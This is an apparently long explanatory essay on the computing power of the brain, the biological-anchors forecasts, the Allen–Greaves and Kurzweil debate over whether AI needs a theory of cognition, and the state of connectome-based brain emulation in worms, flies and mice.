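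Some computers that AI Impacts examined achieved about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would be equivalent to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The brain's TEPS figure comes from multiplying synapses by firing rate, as the spike count does, so a mistake in either number would affect both estimates, although AI Impacts presents the TEPS figure as relatively independent of estimates based on computation. Only the conversion from TEPS to FLOP/s adds new information, and it depends on a small sample of machines.

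### How much detail matters

All the counts above assume that a fairly simple description of each neuron is enough. If thought depends on the chemistry inside cells, matching a brain would take much more computing power. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computing power needed to simulate a scanned human brain in real time at different levels of detail. The last column of the table converts these estimates into H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers.

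| Level | Finest detail in the simulation | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | H100s at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in small parts of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 10 million |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10 billion |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 100 billion |
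| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 1 trillion |
| 9 | Locations of protein complexes | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 10²⁸ |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and Carlsmith points out that one seems inconsistent with the rest. Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs for level 4 are 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOPs per connection and 1,000 time steps a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸.

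In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, most participants expected the necessary detail to lie between levels 4 and 6. Level 6 requires ten million times as much computing as level 4. A level 4 emulation would need about 1,000 H100s, or about 10,000 with the corrected figure. A level 5 emulation of a single brain would need half of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and a level 6 emulation would need 500 times the total sold. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year, the cost of a level 6 emulation would take about 40 years to fall to what level 4 costs now.

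The level of detail needed to simulate a brain depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small-scale events affect the larger scale only in ways a simple rule can summarise. Ordinary computers have this property, so software can emulate an old computer's logic without simulating the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies alter the larger flow. Sandberg and Bostrom think the brain's scale separation might occur at the synapse, where a simple model of signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry, but nobody has established this.

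An emulation has to reproduce how a particular brain works, while Carlsmith asks only for a system that performs the same tasks. Even if emulation required level 6, a machine researcher of a different design might need far less computing.

### A worked example on current hardware

With 10¹¹ neurons, 10⁴ synapses per neuron, one spike a second and one FLOP per spike at each synapse, the brain needs

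10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 1 × 1 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Storing the strength of each synapse in one byte takes 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1,000 terabytes. This figure is optimistic because it omits the wiring diagram, which takes up four of the eight bytes per connection in Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 estimate. If the program reads a synapse's strength only when a spike arrives, it reads 1,000 terabytes a second.

The table compares these needs with the published specifications of Nvidia's B200 and with the largest data centre as of May 2026. The data centre's memory and bandwidth are calculated as if its 760,000 H100 equivalents were actual H100s.

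| | The brain model | One B200 | B200s per brain | Largest data centre | Brains it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁵ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 0.4 | 7.5 × 10²⁰ | 750,000 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 1,000 | 0.19 | 5,200 | 61,000 | 61 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1,000 | 8 | 125 | 2.5 million | 2,500 |

One B200 chip has more than enough arithmetic speed for a brain, but storing the brain's synapses takes over 5,000 of them. The data centre could therefore run about 60 such brains, or more if copies with identical synapses shared one set in memory. If the program had to read every synapse every millisecond instead of only when a spike arrived, each brain would need 125,000 B200s for memory bandwidth alone.

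Connections between chips are another constraint. Identifying one of 10¹¹ neurons takes about five bytes, so a chip that received every spike in the brain would take in 500 gigabytes a second. The B200's direct links can carry that much, but they join only small groups of chips, and the networks between groups are typically several times slower. Engineers would have to place neurons that are heavily connected to each other on the same chips, and how well that worked would depend largely on how local the brain's wiring is.

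A machine that isn't modelled on the brain can need a very different amount of computing. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that roughly correspond to synapse strengths. It uses 32 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). At two FLOPs per parameter and 50 tokens a second, it runs on about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about a three-hundredth of the brain figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Kimi K2 can write working programs at this speed, which makes it more plausible that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more than enough to match a person. It doesn't prove that 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s is enough, because Kimi K2 can't do everything a person can.

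### Computing needed to learn

The estimates so far are for running a mind that already exists. Creating one by machine learning takes far more computing. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra started from several quantities in biology, which she called anchors:

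- **Lifetime:** the computing a human brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, this is 10²⁴ FLOP.
- **Evolution:** the computing done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.
- **Neural network:** the training compute for a model that takes about as much computing to run as a brain, extrapolated from how machine-learning models need more data as they grow.
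- **Genome:** a similar calculation for a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

Cotra gave most weight to the neural-network anchor, for which training compute is the product of three quantities: the FLOPs needed to run the model for one second, the number of examples it learns from, and the seconds of activity in each example. This last quantity, called the horizon length, is roughly how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. If a model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and learns from 10¹⁴ examples, training takes 10³⁰ FLOP when each example lasts a second, 10³³ when it lasts 17 minutes and 10³⁶ when it lasts 12 days, so uncertainty about the horizon length matters as much as uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

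Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to how much the other needs. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, replied that the method was more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it.

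Training runs since then have ruled out the simplest reading of the lifetime anchor. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much compute as the anchor and did not produce a general replacement for human researchers. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about right for the brain, models trained with current methods learn less per FLOP than a growing child does. But Grok 4 used a two-thousandth of the 10³⁰ FLOP in the one-second example, and models trained at Grok 4's scale are already skilled at programming and mathematics, so the larger anchors look too high for at least those abilities.

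Cotra also appears to have underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a narrow measure, has fallen 700-fold since 2019, halving about every nine months. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to find short-horizon training more plausible.

### Hardware without the right software

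Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in May 2008. This exceeded Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but nobody could make Roadrunner do a scientist's job, mainly because nobody knew what program to run. It also had too little memory for the brain model in the worked example.

The roundworm *C. elegans* provides a cleaner test because it has just 302 neurons. Scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, simulating the neurons would take about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, well within the power of a laptop. But according to Carlsmith, as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers did not know enough about how the worm's cells respond and change to build one.

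A brain estimate can therefore support only the claim that a certain amount of computing would be enough with the right software. Carlsmith says this himself and does not try to estimate how hard the software would be to create. If his central figure is right, large AI companies could already afford to run a machine researcher, even if it needed thousands of chips to hold its memory. Their hardware would still be inadequate if the only workable software were an emulation at level 5 or below, in the finer detail of cell chemistry.

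## Whether machines need a scientific theory of human cognition

Fast hardware is useless without the right program, and in October 2011 two critics argued that the program would be a very long time coming. Paul Allen had co-founded Microsoft, and Mark Greaves was a computer scientist who worked for Allen's company Vulcan. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, were answering Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" around 2045, after which machines would outrun all human capabilities. Their essay, which appeared in MIT Technology Review, rests on four premises:

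1. Faster hardware is not enough. Somebody also has to write smarter software.
2. Writing that software requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition.
3. Scientists have barely begun to gain this understanding, and it gets harder to extend as they learn more.
4. Nothing is likely to speed up the science enough to meet Kurzweil's date.

Their conclusion is about timing, since they accept that a singularity might happen one day. The example of the Roadrunner supercomputer supports the first premise.

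### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves call their third premise the complexity brake. They argue that studying any natural system more deeply requires scientists to acquire more specialised knowledge and extend their theories in more complicated ways. The brain is especially hard to study because evolution and experience have shaped each of its circuits separately, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors. Closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation.

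Later research fits this description. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues measured gene activity in more than three million cells from human brains and sorted them into 461 groups and 3,313 subgroups. Their catalogue doesn't show how many of the differences between these groups and subgroups matter for thinking.

Allen and Greaves also argue that science does not advance smoothly, because breakthroughs come unpredictably and sometimes force researchers to revisit questions they thought were settled. One of their examples is long-term potentiation, the lasting increase in a synapse's strength after repeated use. But unpredictable breakthroughs may come early as well as late, so this is a reason to consider Kurzweil's date uncertain, but not a reason to consider it too soon.

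The brake does not determine how slow progress will be either. Suppose that each new level of understanding takes twice as much research as the one before. If the number of researchers stays constant and one level takes 10 years, the next takes 20 and the one after that takes 40. If research effort instead grows by 5 percent a year, it doubles about every 14 years, and new levels arrive at about that interval. Allen and Greaves don't estimate how fast the difficulty rises or how fast the effort grows. AI Impacts' 2015 summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, similarly objects that purely qualitative claims about slow progress can't show that progress will fall short by a particular date.

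Allen and Greaves considered alternatives to a full theory. AI Impacts reads the essay as allowing three sources of software: understanding the brain, duplicating one, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They argued against duplication by comparing the brain to a bird, in a passage that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quoted at the time. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. They were also doubtful about starting from scratch, because they saw little sign that AI research was speeding up and expected the complexity brake to affect it too.

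### Kurzweil's reply

A week later, Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, answered Allen and Greaves's objections that his law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and that such trends hold only until they stop. He compared the law to thermodynamics, in which a gas as a whole behaves very predictably even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He argued that the overall trend is likewise regular even though individual research projects are unpredictable.

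The comparison fits the price of computing better than it fits a theory of cognition. Thousands of companies make small contributions to the price of computing, but the theory might depend on a handful of discoveries, and a handful of random events doesn't average out. Kurzweil's trends also track price-performance and capacity, not how well anyone understands the brain.

Kurzweil had a better argument about the amount of design in a brain. If every circuit had its own design, he reasoned, describing them all would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. The genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for a brain with about 100 trillion connections. At 50 million bytes, that is two million connections per byte, so the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. He suggested that the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern-recognition mechanisms.

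This rules out a separate inborn design for each circuit. But Allen and Greaves had attributed the variation partly to the environment, and Kurzweil grants that learning adds a great deal of information. A short description can also be hard to understand. The genome produces a brain only through the chemistry of growing cells, and nobody can yet work out a brain's wiring from a DNA sequence.

Kurzweil proposed that researchers first learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, then use what they found to design better AI. He denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He therefore shares much of the second premise and disagrees mainly about speed. Yet he also remarked that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. If so, understanding the brain may be helpful but not necessary.

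### The slowdown hypothesis

A few months before this exchange, two researchers at the University of Messina had proposed a similar brake for AI and neuroscience together. Plebe and Perconti (2011), in *The slowdown hypothesis*, accept that people may build human-like machines, and they find none of the philosophical arguments against this compelling. They doubt that progress will accelerate, because each success in simulating one part of human behaviour reveals how complex the rest is. They give three main cases:

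- **Vision.** In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described how cells respond in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. Modellers later simulated these cells, but V1 turned out to do only a small and simple part of the work. Almost nothing was known about the areas beyond it.
- **Language.** In 1990 Jeffrey Elman built a neural network that picked up some grammar and meaning from a vocabulary of a few words. Over the next twenty years, according to Plebe and Perconti, no other model achieved comparable results.
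- **Neurons.** The Hodgkin–Huxley model dates from 1952, and Plebe and Perconti see no later model of similar importance for processes such as signalling across synapses.

They call this good empirical evidence, but admit that they have no knockdown argument that the slowdown is built into the problem.

The first two cases are much weaker now. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, made far fewer mistakes than its rivals at recognising objects in photographs. Two years later, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks optimised for recognising objects also predicted the responses of neurons well beyond V1, without having been fitted to those neurons. Language models now write essays and working programs. The third case has held up better, but it was overstated even in 2011, because Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram had published a widely used model of changing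 synapses in 1997. In vision and language, performance has improved much faster than explanation, although Plebe and Perconti had treated the two as if they would improve together.

Plebe and Perconti also argue that intelligence is partly social, and that a machine would need something like consciousness to imagine what other people are thinking. This may be true of human-like intelligence, but a machine researcher only has to produce good research. Plebe and Perconti do not show that this requires understanding colleagues the way people do.

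### Ability without understanding

The same month, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) disputed the second premise, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. This is only partly right, because a scan, like the map of the worm *C. elegans*'s neurons, records where the parts are but not everything they do. Still, knowing how the parts behave is much less than understanding the whole. An engineer who replaces every switch in an old computer with an equivalent one has to know how a switch behaves but not what program the computer is running.

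Engineers can also find designs by trial and error. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a programmable chip to distinguish two tones. The final circuit worked, but some of its components had no apparent connection to the output, and it worked less well when he disabled them. Steven Byrnes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, cites the experiment as a reason to think that brains, too, do some useful things in ways that are practically impossible to understand. He still expects building brain-inspired AI to be easier than understanding the brain, because its programmers have to understand the learning method but not everything it learns.

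Birds are a poor example for Allen and Greaves, since people built aeroplanes before they understood how birds fly. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo extends this point to a general objection to arguing from the brain's complexity. Evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would work. A brain ten times as large would use far more energy and make birth harder, so natural selection would have favoured efficient wiring over size. Human brains would therefore look just as complicated whether or not a simple but much larger network could match them, so their complexity is almost no evidence either way.

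Kokotajlo and a research assistant also collected data on early engines. The engines' power-to-weight ratio rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo calls this only weak evidence that AI will arrive once computers match the brain, and would like a study of more inventions with counterparts in nature.

Kokotajlo's essay also says that to make a sound objection, a critic has to name a property of the brain, show that transformative AI probably needs it, and show that developers won't find it fairly soon after they have enough computing power. One candidate is the ability to learn from little data. Current systems need far more examples than people do, and a job such as running a company provides few. Kokotajlo thinks this argument is good but isn't yet convinced by it, and it is more specific than anything Allen and Greaves offer.

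### What would count as sufficient detail

How detailed an account of cognition must be depends on its purpose. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and which steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

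Suppose that a child answers 26 when asked for 52 − 38. Three different accounts of subtraction would each succeed at something:

| Purpose of the account | Subtraction example | What it requires in Marr's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour | A statistical model of children's past answers gives 26 a high probability | No particular level, only a reliable link between questions and answers |
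| Explain the mechanism | In each column, the child takes the smaller digit from the larger: 8 − 2 = 6 and 5 − 3 = 2 | The algorithmic level, plus implementation for an account of the brain cells involved |
| Reproduce the ability | A calculator answers 14 | The computational level and any algorithm that works |

The statistical model may contain no information about why the child is wrong, and the calculator's designer didn't need to study children. An intelligence explosion needs only the kind of account the calculator's designer used. A machine researcher has to find better algorithms, whether or not it finds them the way a person would.

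Research is much harder to specify than subtraction, however, because nobody can write down a rule that identifies good scientific ideas the way mathematicians can define the difference between two numbers. This is partly why Allen and Greaves's second premise is appealing. But the difficulty proves the premise only if programmers must write the rule themselves, and machine learning lets them use examples and scores instead.

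### Cognitive architectures

Some psychologists have spent decades building the kind of account Allen and Greaves had in mind, using programs called cognitive architectures. Each program implements a theory of the mind's fixed parts, such as memory, attention and learning, and runs it on tasks. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Allen Newell urged psychologists to build single systems that could account for many experiments instead of writing a separate theory for each. His candidate was Soar, which he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. The other leading example is ACT-R, by John Anderson and colleagues.

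In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere set out what such systems had in common in a model later renamed the Common Model of Cognition. Interalia Magazine's *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding* describes the model as a community-wide effort to consolidate 40 years of research. The model has a small working memory that connects to perception, movement and two long-term memories, a declarative one for facts and a procedural one for if–then rules. In each cycle, which corresponds to about 50 milliseconds of human thought, the system selects and carries out one action that fits the current contents of working memory.

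A simple ACT-R program can work out 4 + 2 by counting, using only facts about which number follows which:

1. A rule responds to the goal of adding. It sets the total to 4 and the count to 0, and requests the number after 4.
2. Declarative memory supplies 5. A second rule changes the total to 5 and requests the number after 0.
3. Memory supplies 1. A third rule changes the count to 1 and requests the number after 5.
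4. Memory supplies 6. The second rule changes the total to 6 and requests the number after 1.
5. Memory supplies 2, and the third rule changes the count to 2.
6. The count now equals the number to be added, so a final rule gives the answer, 6.

The six cycles take 0.3 seconds plus retrieval time. ACT-R calculates retrieval time as Fe^(−A), where F is a constant and A is the fact's activation. The part of A that depends on practice is ln(Σ tⱼ^(−0.5)), where tⱼ is the time since the fact's jth use. If nothing else affects activation, retrieving a fact with four equally old uses takes a quarter of the time it would take with one. Once the program has stored "4 + 2 = 6" as a fact, a single retrieval can replace the counting. ACT-R can therefore explain why children get quicker at sums with practice, and experimenters can check the times it predicts.

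When Soar's rules do not settle which action to take next, it treats the choice as a new problem. It solves that problem and saves the result as a rule, so it can act at once the next time the same choice comes up.

Brain scans also provide some evidence for the Common Model. Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2021) used scans of about 200 people to test how activity in different brain regions affects the others. The model's arrangement of parts fitted the data better than several alternatives. This supports its broad layout but doesn't test how any one part works.

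These programs explain behaviour well at Marr's algorithmic level, but they reproduce an ability only if they have the knowledge it requires. TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft in the 1990s, could carry out many kinds of mission without human control. Programmers wrote most of its more than 5,000 rules after studying what pilots know. An architecture that can add small numbers does not need new fixed parts to fly an aircraft, but somebody has to supply the rules, or the architecture has to learn them. Even with a correct theory of the mind's fixed parts, most of the work of building a machine researcher might therefore remain.

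### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They trained a model on human choices instead of programming a theory of memory or choice. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices, with each person's session written out as text. They built their model, Centaur, by adapting the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict each participant's next choice. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small added set, 0.15 percent as large.

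Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. They scored each model by the negative log-likelihood of each choice, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what the person did. Centaur averaged 0.44, unmodified Llama 0.58, and the models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 percent for the person's choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in nearly every experiment.

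Centaur still predicted people's choices better than Llama in tests that differed more from the training data. One test gave a familiar decision task a new cover story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Another used a gambling task with three options, whereas no gambling task in the training data had exactly three. A third used a set of logical reasoning problems.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating their behaviour from start to finish. A participant's earlier choices reveal habits, such as a tendency to repeat the last answer, and a model can use these to predict the next choice without representing the task well. Binz and colleagues let Centaur run on its own choices in a few tasks and found broadly human patterns. But Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025) found in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the behaviour Centaur generated diverged systematically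 from human data, even though its predictions were accurate.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues also criticised Centaur, reporting that it exceeded human limits. It could recall up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and it gave reaction times of one millisecond when told to respond that fast. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced task descriptions with misleading instructions, such as an order to pick a particular option. Centaur often still predicted the original participants' answers, which suggests that it had learned statistical patterns in the answers that don't depend on understanding the task. The results with the new cover story and the reasoning problems are evidence against pure memorisation, but they do not rule out such shortcuts.

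Researchers who work on cognitive architectures, including Lebiere and Stocco, object to the whole approach. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Mark Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour with no cognition in it. Binz and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. Their paper presents Centaur as a predictive model and leaves turning it into a unified theory as the next step. They also showed how Centaur might help with that step. For one decision experiment, they found choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple written strategy did not, then used them to revise the strategy until it predicted about as well as Centaur while remaining easy to interpret.

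Centaur is therefore good at prediction and may help scientists find explanations, but it adds little to the case that a machine could do research. Llama could already read the tasks and respond to them before the extra training, which made its answers more like those of ordinary participants, including their mistakes. Imitating volunteers in a gambling experiment more closely does not make a model better at AI research.

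### The strongest and weakest premises

Allen and Greaves's strongest premise is their first, that faster hardware is not enough. Everyone in this debate, including Kurzweil, thinks software must improve too. The complexity brake is a plausible description of neuroscience, but without measurements it can't support a date for an intelligence explosion.

The second premise, that scientific understanding must come first, is the easiest to challenge. Language models already write programs without a theory of how people do it, and a brain emulation would require detailed knowledge of the brain's parts rather than a theory of thought. To defend the premise, a critic would have to identify a part of research ability that machines can't acquire through training, search or copying. Learning from little data might qualify, but only if research requires it and larger or better-trained systems still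 lack it.

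## Two routes without a full theory: brain emulation and machine learning

Without a theory of how people do research, engineers could still copy a brain that does it, or train a machine until it can.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation if it also produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It can copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the brain that wrote it. A machine researcher doesn't have to be an emulation, but emulation is attractive because a faithful copy should also cope with untested situations, which come up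 constantly in research.

### From a brain to a program

Emulation begins with scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. The images show where the synapses are, but little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires. They also often miss gap junctions, which connect two neurons electrically. Because scanning destroys the brain, researchers have to record its activity while the animal is alive. No method yet captures individual spikes from 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species.

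Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The cost has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse map would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest software makes key errors at least ten times less often, which could bring the cost of checking down to about the cost of imaging. A mouse map would then cost around half a billion dollars.

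The finished map gives the number of synapses between any two neurons. A simulation also requires data on whether each connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is, and what makes the receiving neuron fire. Modellers usually measure these properties in a few cells, or take them from earlier studies, and apply them to every cell of the same type. This removes differences between cells of one type and gives any misclassified cell the wrong behaviour.

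In the last step, a computer runs the model, ideally connected to a simulated body that responds to its signals. For mammal brains, computer memory and the links between chips limit this step more than arithmetic does. Most models leave out hormones and other slow chemical signals, and many keep the strength of every synapse fixed. A copy of a scientist's brain with fixed synapses might be able to think about a problem, but it could not form lasting memories of what it found.

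### Fruit flies

Some of the most advanced work is on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped the brain of an adult female, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. A companion study sorted the neurons into more than 8,400 types. The map leaves out more than half of the about 130 million synapses that software detected in the whole brain, mostly because one end was on a branch too small to assign to a neuron.

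Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a slightly smaller version of this map into a working model. Every neuron follows a simple spiking rule like the one used in the estimates of the brain's computing power, and the number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. The effect of a single synapse was the only free parameter, and they took the other settings from earlier studies.

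To test the model, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies and watched whether the flies extended the proboscis, the mouthpart they feed with. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this movement, and ten of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Predicting "no" for every type would have scored 87 percent, so it is more informative that the model found ten of the 14 types that cause the movement, with one false alarm.

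Some of the model's errors probably come from things the wiring map leaves out. Neurons in the model are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. In a living fly, inhibiting a neuron can release others further along the circuit from inhibition. One cell type that the model got wrong also appears to rely on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act well beyond the synapse.

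Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same rule and settings to a map of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. They first tested 15 pathways with known functions. In seven, the signal got through, disappeared when they shuffled the wiring, and met a criterion for the fly's behaviour that they had set in advance. The escape signal didn't reach the motor neuron for jumping until they added a connection by hand, because the map omits a gap junction that the signal crosses in real flies. An odour activated 68 percent of the neurons that store memories of smells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. To get close to that range, they had to weaken one class of connection to 15 percent of its original strength.

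They then connected the model to a simulated body using two fixed rules, one to convert smells and approaching objects into sensory signals and the other to convert motor signals into steps. In nine arenas with walls and 32 odour sources, the simulated flies reached 95 percent of the sources. Simulated flies whose neurons each had the same number and kind of connections, but with different partners, reached only 18 percent. This is good evidence that the measured wiring matters. But the successful flies did not steer like real ones. Activating the steering neurons on one side turned them away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

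Realistic behaviour without such a comparison is much weaker evidence. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm *C. elegans*'s nervous system to a simulated fly body, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well in place of the worm's nervous system, because only the translating network was trained.

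Brunton released this work shortly after Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had also used training to join its brain and body models, and had not published enough detail to show that a random network would do worse. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, acknowledged that the model was not a full copy of a fly. Eon still plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

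A newly released map of the male fly's nervous system led to another wave of demonstrations in September 2026, including a video of a fly playing the game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber model was overtrained on one music track and made little use of what the fly saw.

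### Why the worm is still hard

*C. elegans* seems like it should be the easiest animal to emulate, and biologists have made about ten more maps of its wiring since the first. But much of the information they still lack isn't in a wiring map.

In most of the worm's neurons, voltage rises and falls gradually instead of spiking, so a modeller has to know each cell's electrical properties. Researchers mostly measure these in one or a few cells at a time in an immobilised worm. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, partly because of chemicals released outside synapses. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that activity models based on the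 wiring have looked little like activity in living worms, although two newer preprints found that the wiring could still help predict it.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite findings that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can vary between worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much this matters. Recording neural activity is difficult because the worm bends as it moves, and the best recordings cover only about half of its neurons.

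OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, can reproduce a worm's basic crawling. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of 136 neurons, can move in a zigzag towards a chemical. Its makers checked five neurons against direct electrical measurements and estimated the properties of the rest by grouping similar cells. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if accuracy kept improving with more data at the same rate.

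The worm may be harder to emulate in some ways than larger animals, because mammalian neurons rely much more on spikes. Progress has also been slow partly because few people work directly on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that there are fewer than 500 worldwide.

### Mice and humans

In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The block of tissue contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. Before scanning the tissue, the team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so the data combine wiring and activity from the same animal. But people have checked the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons, and the block is about 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres.

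The table gives the state of the work on five animals, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All | About half | Crawling, approaching a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing not fully checked | About 80% | Eye control and a swimming reflex |
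| Fruit fly | 139,255 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands | Parts of feeding and grooming, finding odours |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | About 1 million | Circuits in small parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% | Small samples from patients | No behaviour from a copied brain |

Computer clusters have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain. Because these simulations used simplified neurons and wiring that nobody measured in an actual person, they tested the hardware but not the ability to copy a brain.

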